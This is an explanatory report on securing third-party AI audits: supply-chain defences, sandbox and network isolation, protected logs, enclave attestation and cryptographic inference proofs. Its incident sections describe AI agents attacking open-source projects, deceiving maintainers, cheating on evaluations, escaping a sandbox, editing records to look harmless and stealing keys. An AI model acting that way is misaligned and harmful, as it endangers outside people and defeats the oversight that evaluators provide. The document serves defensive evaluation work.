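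Auditors can still check relationships that must hold whatever the true answer is, which software testers call metamorphic testing. If they add ten clearly compliant replies to the log, the compliance count should rise by ten. If the scorer uses fixed rules, reordering the replies or changing the model's name should not change any marks. These checks would expose a harness whose marks depend on the model's name, but they could miss one that reports a 2% compliance rate when the true rate is 8%.

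## Protecting the environment in which the audit runs

A harness that passes every test before an audit can still fail during it. The harness shares a machine with other programs, holds keys, and often gives an AI agent a place to run commands. Malware in a dependency could steal the keys or change the results, and the agent could harm the audit or people unconnected to it. Auditors can limit both dangers with largely the same protections.

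### What an evaluator has that is worth stealing

Someone who steals an ordinary customer's API key can run up a bill, but an evaluator's key may give access to an unreleased model or to one with its safeguards off. AISI, for instance, can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests (*Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, AISI, 2026). Some evaluators also hold model weights, lists of weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed, and unpublished test questions. If the questions leak, they may end up in a later model's training data, and a high score might then show only that the model had seen them before.

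Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the most detailed account of these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies and evaluation groups. Google supported the project.

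The study describes seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the evaluation ends. It treats real-world misuse as a possible outcome of these risks. It also rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

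| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers, through an API | Bypassing of safeguards |
| Weights and activations, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Weights and activations, to change | Manipulation; bypassing of safeguards; real-world misuse; access that stays open |
| Training data | Reconstruction of methods; accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
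| Tools and outside systems connected to the model | Access that stays open |
| The servers that run the model | Stolen credentials; access that stays open |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. The row on tools comes closest to describing a supply chain attack on an audit. It is rated high because a backdoor in a connected tool could give an attacker lasting access. The same row treats stolen credentials as not applicable, but an earlier table in the study lists API credentials as part of this kind of access and links them to credential theft. The earlier table is the better guide for auditors, since a harness needs an API key to reach a commercial model.

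Most of the study's real examples come from outside AI evaluation. In one, from August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of customer data. An evaluator is in much the same position as Drift, because attackers who can't break into an AI company directly may be able to get in through an evaluator it trusts.

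The malware in the March 2026 release of LiteLLM searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package registry tokens, database passwords and command history, according to Willison. Nobody has publicly reported that it took an evaluator's key to an unreleased model. But it took whatever it found, so a thief could have obtained such a key without knowing that the victim was an evaluator.

The RUSI study is less help with this kind of theft than its subject suggests. It assigns every technical protection to the developer and nearly everything else to the developer and evaluator jointly, leaving nothing to the evaluator alone. But malware in a harness runs on the evaluator's machine, which the developer usually doesn't control. The study also excludes harm that starts with the model, and AISI had a serious incident of that kind two months after the study came out.

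### Separate machines and short-lived keys

The first protection is to run the audit on dedicated machines. An engineer at FutureSearch received the malicious version of LiteLLM through a code editor. A machine with no editor, email or other projects gives malware fewer ways in.

It also helps to run the agent under test, the scorer, and the harness with its keys on three separate machines. The harness calls the model from its own machine and passes only the model's commands to the agent's machine, so the agent's machine never needs a key. Virtual machines are safer for this than containers, because containers on one computer share its operating system kernel. AISI published a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

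An agent can learn a good deal about its operators even if it never escapes its sandbox. In another AISI experiment, an open-source agent called OpenClaw worked inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, it identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that learns who is testing it may behave differently, so auditors should remove user names, project names and old files from the sandbox before a run.

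Hurel and colleagues recommend that auditors work in an environment from which nobody can copy the model's weights, so that the auditors don't have to hold the most valuable secret themselves. Such an environment normally belongs to the developer, which makes it a poor choice if the auditors suspect the company of interfering, because they would depend on that company for their machines.

The second protection is to limit each key's permissions and make it expire quickly. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends both, and advises testers to use credentials they can revoke quickly. If malware steals a key at a random moment in a 60-day audit, a key that lasts for the whole audit will work for another 30 days on average, while one that lasts four hours will work for about two hours. A key that expires will also stop working even if its owner forgets to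 revoke it, as LiteLLM forgot to do before the October attack.

Short-lived keys help less if the malware stays on the machine, because it can steal each new key. Narrow permissions still limit the damage, for example by restricting a key to one model, one network address, and the number of requests the test needs.

Commercial providers don't always offer keys like these, but auditors can run their own service between the audit and the provider. AISI's Engineering Playbook describes such a layer, which lets the organisation audit researchers' calls to model providers and control costs. A service like this could keep the developer's real key and give each run a temporary one. Like LiteLLM, it would be a gateway and just as tempting a target, so it needs its own machine, locked dependencies and as few features as possible.

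### Restricting the network

Most malware that steals credentials has to send them out over the network. If the harness's machine can reach only the model provider and the place where it stores logs, the theft will usually fail even if the malware runs. Restricting network access also limits what an agent can do to outsiders, but it doesn't stop malware that only changes scores.

Auditors have to check that the restriction works. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet. To look for similar cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It takes much less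 work to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the run, and to cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

An approved list of destinations can also allow more than it seems to. Agents often need to install packages, so a tester might approve a public package registry and nothing else. But registries accept uploads as well as downloads, and services connected to them may fetch pages from elsewhere. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, to reach the internet. A private mirror that agents can only download from is safer, and auditors who lock their dependencies may already have one.

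### Keeping logs and scoring out of reach

An agent that can edit the log of its own run could remove the evidence of what it did. The harness should send each entry to another machine as soon as it is complete, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. In AISI's July incident, one agent edited its earlier activity on a public website to make it look harmless after someone publicly questioned what it was doing. An agent with access to AISI's logs might have edited those too.

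Logs on a separate machine are still only as accurate as the harness that writes them. The service that holds the keys handles every request and reply, so it can keep a second record for auditors to compare with the harness's log.

Scoring should also run outside the agent's sandbox. If the scorer for a hacking task runs inside it, the agent may be able to read the answer or alter the check. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers can't assume that an agent will leave the scorer alone.

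A safer method is to end the run, copy the agent's answer and any files it produced to a clean machine, and score them there. The correct answers stay on that machine throughout. A scorer that follows fixed rules needs no network access, but a judge model has to reach its provider. The agent's answer could also contain instructions addressed to the judge, and using separate machines doesn't prevent this. Auditors need to test the judge with such answers and use fixed rules wherever the task allows.

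Some tasks are hard to score this way. For example, to check whether a website still works after the agent has changed it, the scorer needs a running copy of the site, not just its files. Auditors can usually save the whole virtual machine and restart it elsewhere, though this takes extra time and storage.

### When the model under test causes the harm

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which agents try to solve security challenges. It ran seven models 122 times in all. Internet access was on and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's monitoring noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then went through the transcripts. They found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations:

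| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent under test attempted a supply chain attack. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the people responsible for it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

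The percentages are a rough guide at best because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence. If those models misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would still be about a 10% chance (0.95⁴⁴) of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

The test itself contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going outside the task's intended scope. But agents also went outside the scope in some runs where the description was correct. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave people alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. Its monitoring was general and not designed to follow an evaluation as it ran. The alert came three days after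 the behaviour began on July 25.

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into the model's part in the incident. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated repeats of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

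These findings make it hard to rely on instructions. A model that says an attack would do harm and carries it out anyway may ignore a prompt telling it not to. The Australian guidance also warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI now holds that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI promised three changes after the incident. Staff must now justify giving an evaluation internet access, which was previously standard in cyber tests. New monitoring tracks each run live and can flag or block actions outside the run's scope. Evaluation designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved as intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that all three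 changes were in place, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that most evaluation work could resume.

### GPT-6 Astra and RubyGems

AISI has also begun to test for this behaviour. On September 28, it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. This result doesn't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models will be safer to test than older ones.

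Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found that OpenAI's agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a software registry, on May 11 and 12. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. The agents uploaded another 83 packages in June. Many of the packages retrieved public documents from British local government websites.

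The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a flaw that was unknown at the time. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the agents succeeded. The attempted theft was potentially much more serious than the flood of packages, because a stolen key might let someone publish a new version of a package that people already trust. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, according to Willison's (2026) post on *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*.

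Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and conversations with the registry's staff, without access to OpenAI's records. They attributed the packages to OpenAI partly because hundreds had "oai" in their names, though such names are easy to fake. Willison was more convinced by the resemblance to an earlier incident on a German wiki, for which OpenAI had already accepted responsibility. OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own. It said they had used RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", and that it was still reviewing what its agents had done during training and evaluation. In the statement as quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), OpenAI did not mention the attempt to steal keys.

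According to Kitts and colleagues, people in the RubyGems community said that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison suggests that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs four months later or knew and kept quiet. An evaluator could easily have the same trouble finding an attack in its logs. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, which it can do only because it kept the transcripts.

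None of these cases shows a model tampering with its own audit. The targets were outside projects and people, and AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's systems. Kitts and colleagues report a closer case, in which agents used Ruby packages to exploit Artifactory, a program for storing and mirroring packages, inside OpenAI's infrastructure. That system belonged to the developer, not an evaluator, though an auditor's private mirror might run on the same program.

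An agent that one group is testing could also harm another group's audit indirectly, by getting malicious code into an open-source package that the other group's harness needs. Nobody has reported this. But Muncaster also describes an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, after they escaped a sandbox with no internet connection. He doesn't report that they changed any of the models or libraries that auditors download from Hugging Face.

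### Realistic tests and closed environments

AISI had a good reason to leave internet access on. A human attacker would have it, and an agent that's offline can't download tools or look things up, so a test without internet access may underestimate what the model could do. If a developer then releases the model because it scored low, that could do far more damage than a badly contained test.

But open access also made AISI's measurements less accurate, so tighter containment would have improved both safety and accuracy. If an agent spends its time trying to deceive outsiders, evaluators learn little about whether it could have solved the challenge. And once later agents found what an earlier one had left behind, their runs no longer measured what a model could do from a fresh start.

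For most tests of capability, a closed network well stocked with tools, documentation and simulated targets is probably realistic enough. Building one takes work, and a model may do worse if something it needs is missing. Auditors can search the transcripts for failed downloads and add the missing items after checking that they are safe.

Simulated targets are a bigger problem in tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model that recognises a simulation may act differently. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the repeated tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Testing the models on real people might settle the question, but no evaluator could justify it.

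Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it thinks nothing is real. In July, Mythos 5 also reasoned that it was in a simulation when it was dealing with real people, and that belief did not protect them. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret, so auditors should report it with more caution.

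Poor containment can also prevent an evaluator from testing at all. AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations stopped at the end of July, and it could not resume most of its work for about nine weeks. Building a closed range also takes time, but an evaluator can do that before a developer sends it a model.

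## Proving to others which software and model produced a result

Suppose auditors report that a model complied with 40 of 500 harmful requests. They locked their software, tested the scorer and protected the logs, but a regulator or customer who reads the report saw none of this. These readers need evidence of which model answered, which requests it received and which code scored the replies. A signed record is the easiest evidence to provide. Special hardware and cryptographic proofs can reduce how much readers have to take on trust.

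### Signed records

The record should list a hash of every file that affected the score, including the test set, lock file, container images, settings and logs. Auditors who hold the model's weights can hash those too. Auditors without the weights can record only the provider's model name, the dates, and the provider's ID for each request. The auditors then sign the list and enter the signature in a public log, which shows when they signed it.

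The auditors can commit to the replies without publishing them. They hash each of the 500 replies, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. This is the root of a Merkle tree, and it commits them to every reply. If someone later disputes a reply, the auditors can reveal it along with about nine other hashes, and the reader can recalculate the root. The auditors need to add a long random number to anything short or predictable before hashing it. This test has only 501 possible results, so without the random number anyone could hash them all and find the one the auditors committed to.

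If the auditors are honest, readers can use the record to see exactly what to reproduce and to check whether anyone has changed a file since. Readers can rerun a test of an open-weight model, though rounding may change some replies. They can't do that with a closed model, and a dishonest auditor could sign replies that no model produced. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) make the same point about developers, who could invent their published outputs. Malware could also alter the replies before an honest auditor signs them.

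### How a processor can vouch for a run

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-protected area of a processor that can attest which code it runs. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this can support an evaluation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret in each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. It also publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
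2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the firmware up to the evaluation program, before that layer runs. The combined hash is the measurement.
3. The verifier, who might be the auditor or the developer, sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement, and a new public key for encrypting messages to the enclave.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurement matches the expected value. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
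5. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and returns the result.

One common way to combine the hashes is m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ h₂), where m₁ is the measurement so far, h₂ is the hash of the next layer, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. A change to any layer therefore changes the final measurement.

The verifier also needs a trustworthy expected measurement. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone can build it and calculate the measurement. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that if the software is secret, an outsider can confirm only that something with a particular hash is running. The processor's firmware is usually secret, so users have to trust its maker. Trask and colleagues find this acceptable partly because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud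 operator can't alter it to target one of them.

If the harness runs in an enclave but calls the model through an ordinary API, the signed report covers the harness and the replies it received, but not which model produced them. Proving that requires running the model in an enclave too.

### What researchers have built

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attestable Audits* an early prototype they built at Cambridge using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclave signs a statement linking the audit score to hashes of the model, audit code and test data. They used it to test a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

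The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to compression and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The enclave probably had little effect, since the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on ordinary processors.

The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclaves couldn't use a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 21.7 times, because, judging by its prices, it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, 500 replies of 1,000 tokens each would take more than three days.

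Schnabl and colleagues designed the system to withstand attackers who intercept network traffic, control the host computer or have physical access to it. The design does not cover attacks that merely stop the audit from running. Users still have to trust Amazon, which supplies both the cloud service and the technology used to verify it.

Newer hardware removes much of the overhead. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Most of them work for Google or OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They tested the model on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and a second private set about harmful content in Singapore. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first such test to protect both one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark.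 A 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic had used GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five rows of data.

They put the overhead at less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 Nvidia article. Schnabl and colleagues wrote that large models were a problem because GPU enclaves couldn't span several GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell generation can protect several GPUs at once, including the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Signing each reply separately would add some delay, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes using a Merkle tree so that a single hardware signature covers a whole batch.

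Both sides may also have code they want to keep secret. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, each party approves the other's code before it runs. A party can hide parts of its code if the software checks that those parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This protects the secrets, but it doesn't show that the hidden code scores replies correctly.

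### When the hardware has a flaw

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted execution environments. If a flaw exposes the enclave's memory, someone could steal the weights or test questions, though the score might still be right. If a flaw exposes the signing key, someone could produce a valid report for a test that never took place. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that people with physical access to a server could obtain such keys.

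That matters for audits because the developer may own the servers. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude, but a provider that could extract the key on its own wouldn't need to collude. In their pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider. There is no sign that Google interfered, but a sceptical reader might prefer a test in someone else's data centre.

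Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that readers can choose which report to trust. But every extra platform receives the secret weights and test questions, and a flaw in any one platform could leak both. Verifiers can also reject chips with outdated firmware. If the cryptography built into a chip becomes obsolete, however, its owner may have to replace the hardware, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

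### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can also prove which model gave a reply without asking readers to trust a chip. It first publishes a commitment c to its weights W, such as a hash. For a prompt x and a reply y, it then proves this statement:

There is a W such that H(W) = c and f(x, W) = y.

Here f is the calculation that turns a prompt into a reply. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the reader that the statement is true without revealing W.

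The reader can check such a proof without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a developer says that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The reader can choose a random list of numbers r and check whether A(Br) = Cr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the numbers in r are drawn from a large enough range. Proofs for language models use more elaborate versions of this idea, and the developer has to show that thousands of such steps fit together.

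South and colleagues demonstrated this for several kinds of model in 2024. Their largest language model by computation, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters (learned numbers), and proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. They concluded that the method was too slow for frontier models.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with outside researchers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another, and compares both with zkLLM, a system from 2024:

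| System | Largest model | Proving time | Keeps weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for one inference | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, averaged over batches | Yes |

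Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still has a computing overhead of 72 to 94 times compared with running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve would take about 78 minutes on one H100 to produce proofs for 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would fill about 9 gigabytes, and checking them on a 24-thread processor would take a little over two hours.

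Those proofs might cover less than an auditor expects. Solberg reports that by default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. For a longer reply, auditors would need an optional setting that checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a shortened reply as genuine. If a model began with a refusal and then gave harmful instructions anyway, someone could cut off the instructions and still have a valid proof.

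Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices between tokens. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 500 such requests would cost about $32. But Sable's proofs leak information, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models. Auditors can rerun these models for much less, but a proof is still useful to readers who lack the hardware.

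FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary inference uses rounded numbers, and the result can vary with the hardware, so both systems use versions of the model that calculate with whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick disagreed with the ordinary one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a developer served the whole-number version to everyone, the proof would apply directly to the deployed model. Otherwise, an audit needs to show that the two versions behave alike on the audit's test.

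In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from models as companies normally serve them. The main demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead describes a method that checks only part of the calculation, which takes milliseconds but reveals some of the model's weights with each check.

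The proof software also needs checking. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They supply a slow verifier written in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. An attacker could replace the fast verifier with one that accepts any proof, so readers should check important results with both verifiers.

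### A compromised harness can still produce a valid proof

These methods prove that particular code ran, or that a particular model gave a reply, but not that the code measures what the auditors think it does. If a tampered scorer turned a compliance rate of 8% into 2%, as in the earlier example, an enclave would run the scorer as written and sign the false result. The signature would be genuine, and every hash would match if the auditors had calculated the expected values from the same tampered package.

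Imamura acknowledges this limit and compares it to Thompson's compromised compiler. Rebuilding the harness from its public source wouldn't reveal an error in the source itself, such as Inspect's scoring bugs.

An enclave can make a scoring fault harder to find. The systems described by Schnabl, Trask and their colleagues return a summary of the results, which protects the parties' secrets but may prevent auditors from reading the replies. Auditors could put known answers among the real requests and have the enclave report separately how the scorer marked them. They could also agree in advance with the developer that an independent reviewer may read a random sample of the replies.

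A cryptographic proof of each reply helps more if the auditors publish the prompts and replies. Readers can then see whether part of a prompt was missing and mark the replies with their own scorer. Such proofs are less useful for tests of agents, because a proof that the model wrote a command doesn't show what happened when the sandbox ran it. South and colleagues note that proving a score privately would be much harder if the scorer had to run code that the model wrote.

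Imamura also proposes using enclaves to check secret software. One enclave builds the program from its source code and another runs security checks on the same source, so outsiders can learn the results without seeing the code. Imamura's working example runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security problems, on Python code. Such checks could find some dangerous code in a secret harness, but they would probably miss a scorer that marks too many replies as refusals. Someone could also tamper with the checking tool.

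Valid proofs also don't reveal how many other tests someone ran. Suppose a model's true compliance rate is 6%, above the developer's 5% limit. A test of 500 randomly chosen requests would still have about a 20% chance of finding a rate of 5% or less. Someone who ran five such tests, each with new requests, would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one passing result, and could publish only that one. Imamura recommends that the people relying on an audit specify the required tests. Auditors could also record the planned number of runs in a public log before they start.

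### Is the deployed model the one that was tested?

A perfect record of a test doesn't prove that customers get the same model. A provider might switch to a cheaper one after the audit, or use the audited model only when it recognises a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this kind of evasion as one way a provider could hide a substitution.

Auditors can look for statistical signs that a provider has switched models. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that compares the texts a provider returns with the probabilities the advertised model would have given them. The auditor needs the model's weights to calculate those probabilities, so this won't work for most closed models. An honest provider may also use different settings or numerical precision from the auditor's, which a careless auditor could mistake for a different model. Providers that substitute another model for only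 a small share of requests are especially hard to catch.

Hashes give a more direct link. In the third stage of Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers also use the model through an enclave. Before answering, the enclave checks the model's hash against the signed audit result and stops if they don't match. Each reply comes with a signed report connecting it to the audited model and its score. A provider would have to run its whole public service in enclaves to offer this to everyone.

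The design also lets auditors test a compressed model while customers use the original. The enclave can prove that the compressed model was made from the original, but not that the two behave the same way.

South and colleagues suggest that a provider using cryptographic proofs answer first and prove a reply later if a customer challenges it. The calculation for planted answers applies here too, so 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that secretly used another model for 5% of its replies. The provider must not know in advance which replies customers will challenge, and it should sign each reply so that it can't deny having sent it. It also has to record any random choices the model made, or it may be unable to prove an honest reply.

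The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt, safety filter or limit on reasoning. The developer therefore needs to commit to those settings as well, and to prove that customers' requests use them. Any change to the settings will produce a new hash, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt. The hash can't show which changes affect safety, so developers and auditors will have to agree beforehand which ones require a new audit.

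## Correcting an audit after a tool proves compromised, and who is responsible

Even a carefully signed audit may need correcting, because the auditors can learn weeks later that one of their tools was malicious. They then have to find the runs it affected, deal with any stolen keys, and decide which results are still valid.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluation group spends two weeks testing an unreleased model with twelve evaluations of 500 requests each. Early in the second week, after the first five evaluations, an attacker publishes a malicious version of the group's gateway library on PyPI. Two of the group's four machines reinstall their software while that version is available, and they run three of the remaining seven evaluations with the malicious version. The group publishes its report before it hears of the attack.

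### Finding the affected runs

If the group recorded the hash of every package for each run, it can search those records for the malicious file's hash and find the three evaluations within minutes. Otherwise it has to look for traces of the file.

After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM suggested two ways to check for the malicious versions, and both can miss an infection. One is a command that shows which version is installed, but a machine that has since updated will look clean. The other is a pair of scripts, contributed by a user, that search the logs of build services for the malicious version numbers. By default they cover jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. PyPI's timings put the quarantine at about 13:11, so the scripts would skip a job that started at 12:50 and installed the malware. They also report no match if a log no longer exists or the person running them isn't allowed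 to read it. Auditors who use them should widen the time window and count unreadable logs as unknown.

At least three evaluations were affected. The malware may have stolen SSH keys to the group's other two machines, so the group also has to check who logged in to those.

### Preserving evidence and replacing credentials

One person can disconnect the infected machines from the network and copy their disks and memory while another uses a clean machine to revoke keys. These two jobs should happen at the same time because thieves may start using stolen keys within hours, as they did after the October attack on LiteLLM.

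LiteLLM's March advice sensibly starts with credentials, but it lists removing the malicious file before preserving evidence. Auditors should copy the file before removing it, because it may help them work out whether any results changed.

LiteLLM advises treating every credential on an affected system as stolen, including any in configuration files. The group should test that each old key has stopped working, since both Aqua and LiteLLM suffered a second attack through a credential they had failed to revoke.

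An auditor cannot revoke a test question once it has been stolen. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, prepares for leaks by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find. A group without private tasks for comparison may have to retire any questions that were on the infected machines.

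### Deciding whether to re-score or rerun

Security researchers may report that a malicious package only steals credentials. Their report is good evidence that the audit's results are intact if they have read all the code and the package can't download more. If the package installs a backdoor, as LiteLLM's October release did, the attacker could have run anything afterwards, and reading the package won't show whether the attacker changed the results.

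The group's gateway handled every request and reply, so the group compares the gateway's logs with records from outside the infected machines. For one evaluation, the provider's records match the logs for all 500 requests and replies, and re-scoring the replies on a clean machine gives the same results. The group keeps that result, though a sceptic might still want a rerun if the provider is also the developer under audit. The group reruns the second evaluation because the provider kept no records of it. It also reruns the third, which tested an agent in a sandbox on an infected machine, because the group can't tell from the replies alone what happened.

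Suppose the second evaluation originally found that the model complied with 10 of 500 harmful requests, and the rerun finds 40. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance far less than once in 10,000 attempts. But this doesn't prove that the attacker changed the first result, because the developer may have updated the model in between. The group needs to confirm that it tested the same version both times. If the developer has retired that version, the group can't repeat the test and should withdraw the result or mark it as unverified.

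The amount of work depends heavily on what the group kept:

| Records | Evaluations in doubt | Evaluations to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Package hashes for each run, logs on a separate machine, and some provider records | 3 | 2 |
| Package hashes and separate logs, but no provider records | 3 | 3 |
| The date of each run and separate logs, but no list of packages | 7 | 7 |
| No list of packages, and all logs in a folder that every machine could edit | 12 | 12 |

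In the last row, the first five evaluations finished before the malicious release existed, but the malware could have edited their logs later. If every evaluation takes equally long, two reruns take a little over two days and a full repeat takes another two weeks. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit, lasting a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a full repeat could be very expensive.

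Evaluators have already used saved logs to recheck old results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating, which let it find cases without running the models again. NIST reports that on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, GPT-5 used a solution it had found online in three cases, and o3 did so in one.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends that outside evaluators keep full logs for both the judge and the model. The network has ten members, including the EU, Britain and the United States. Its guidance asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the commit hash of their code. When they find a problem, they should document it and consider rerunning the affected parts.

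However, a commit hash identifies the group's own code but not the packages installed with it. An evaluator could follow this advice exactly and still be unable to tell which three runs were affected, unless it had committed its lock file with the code.

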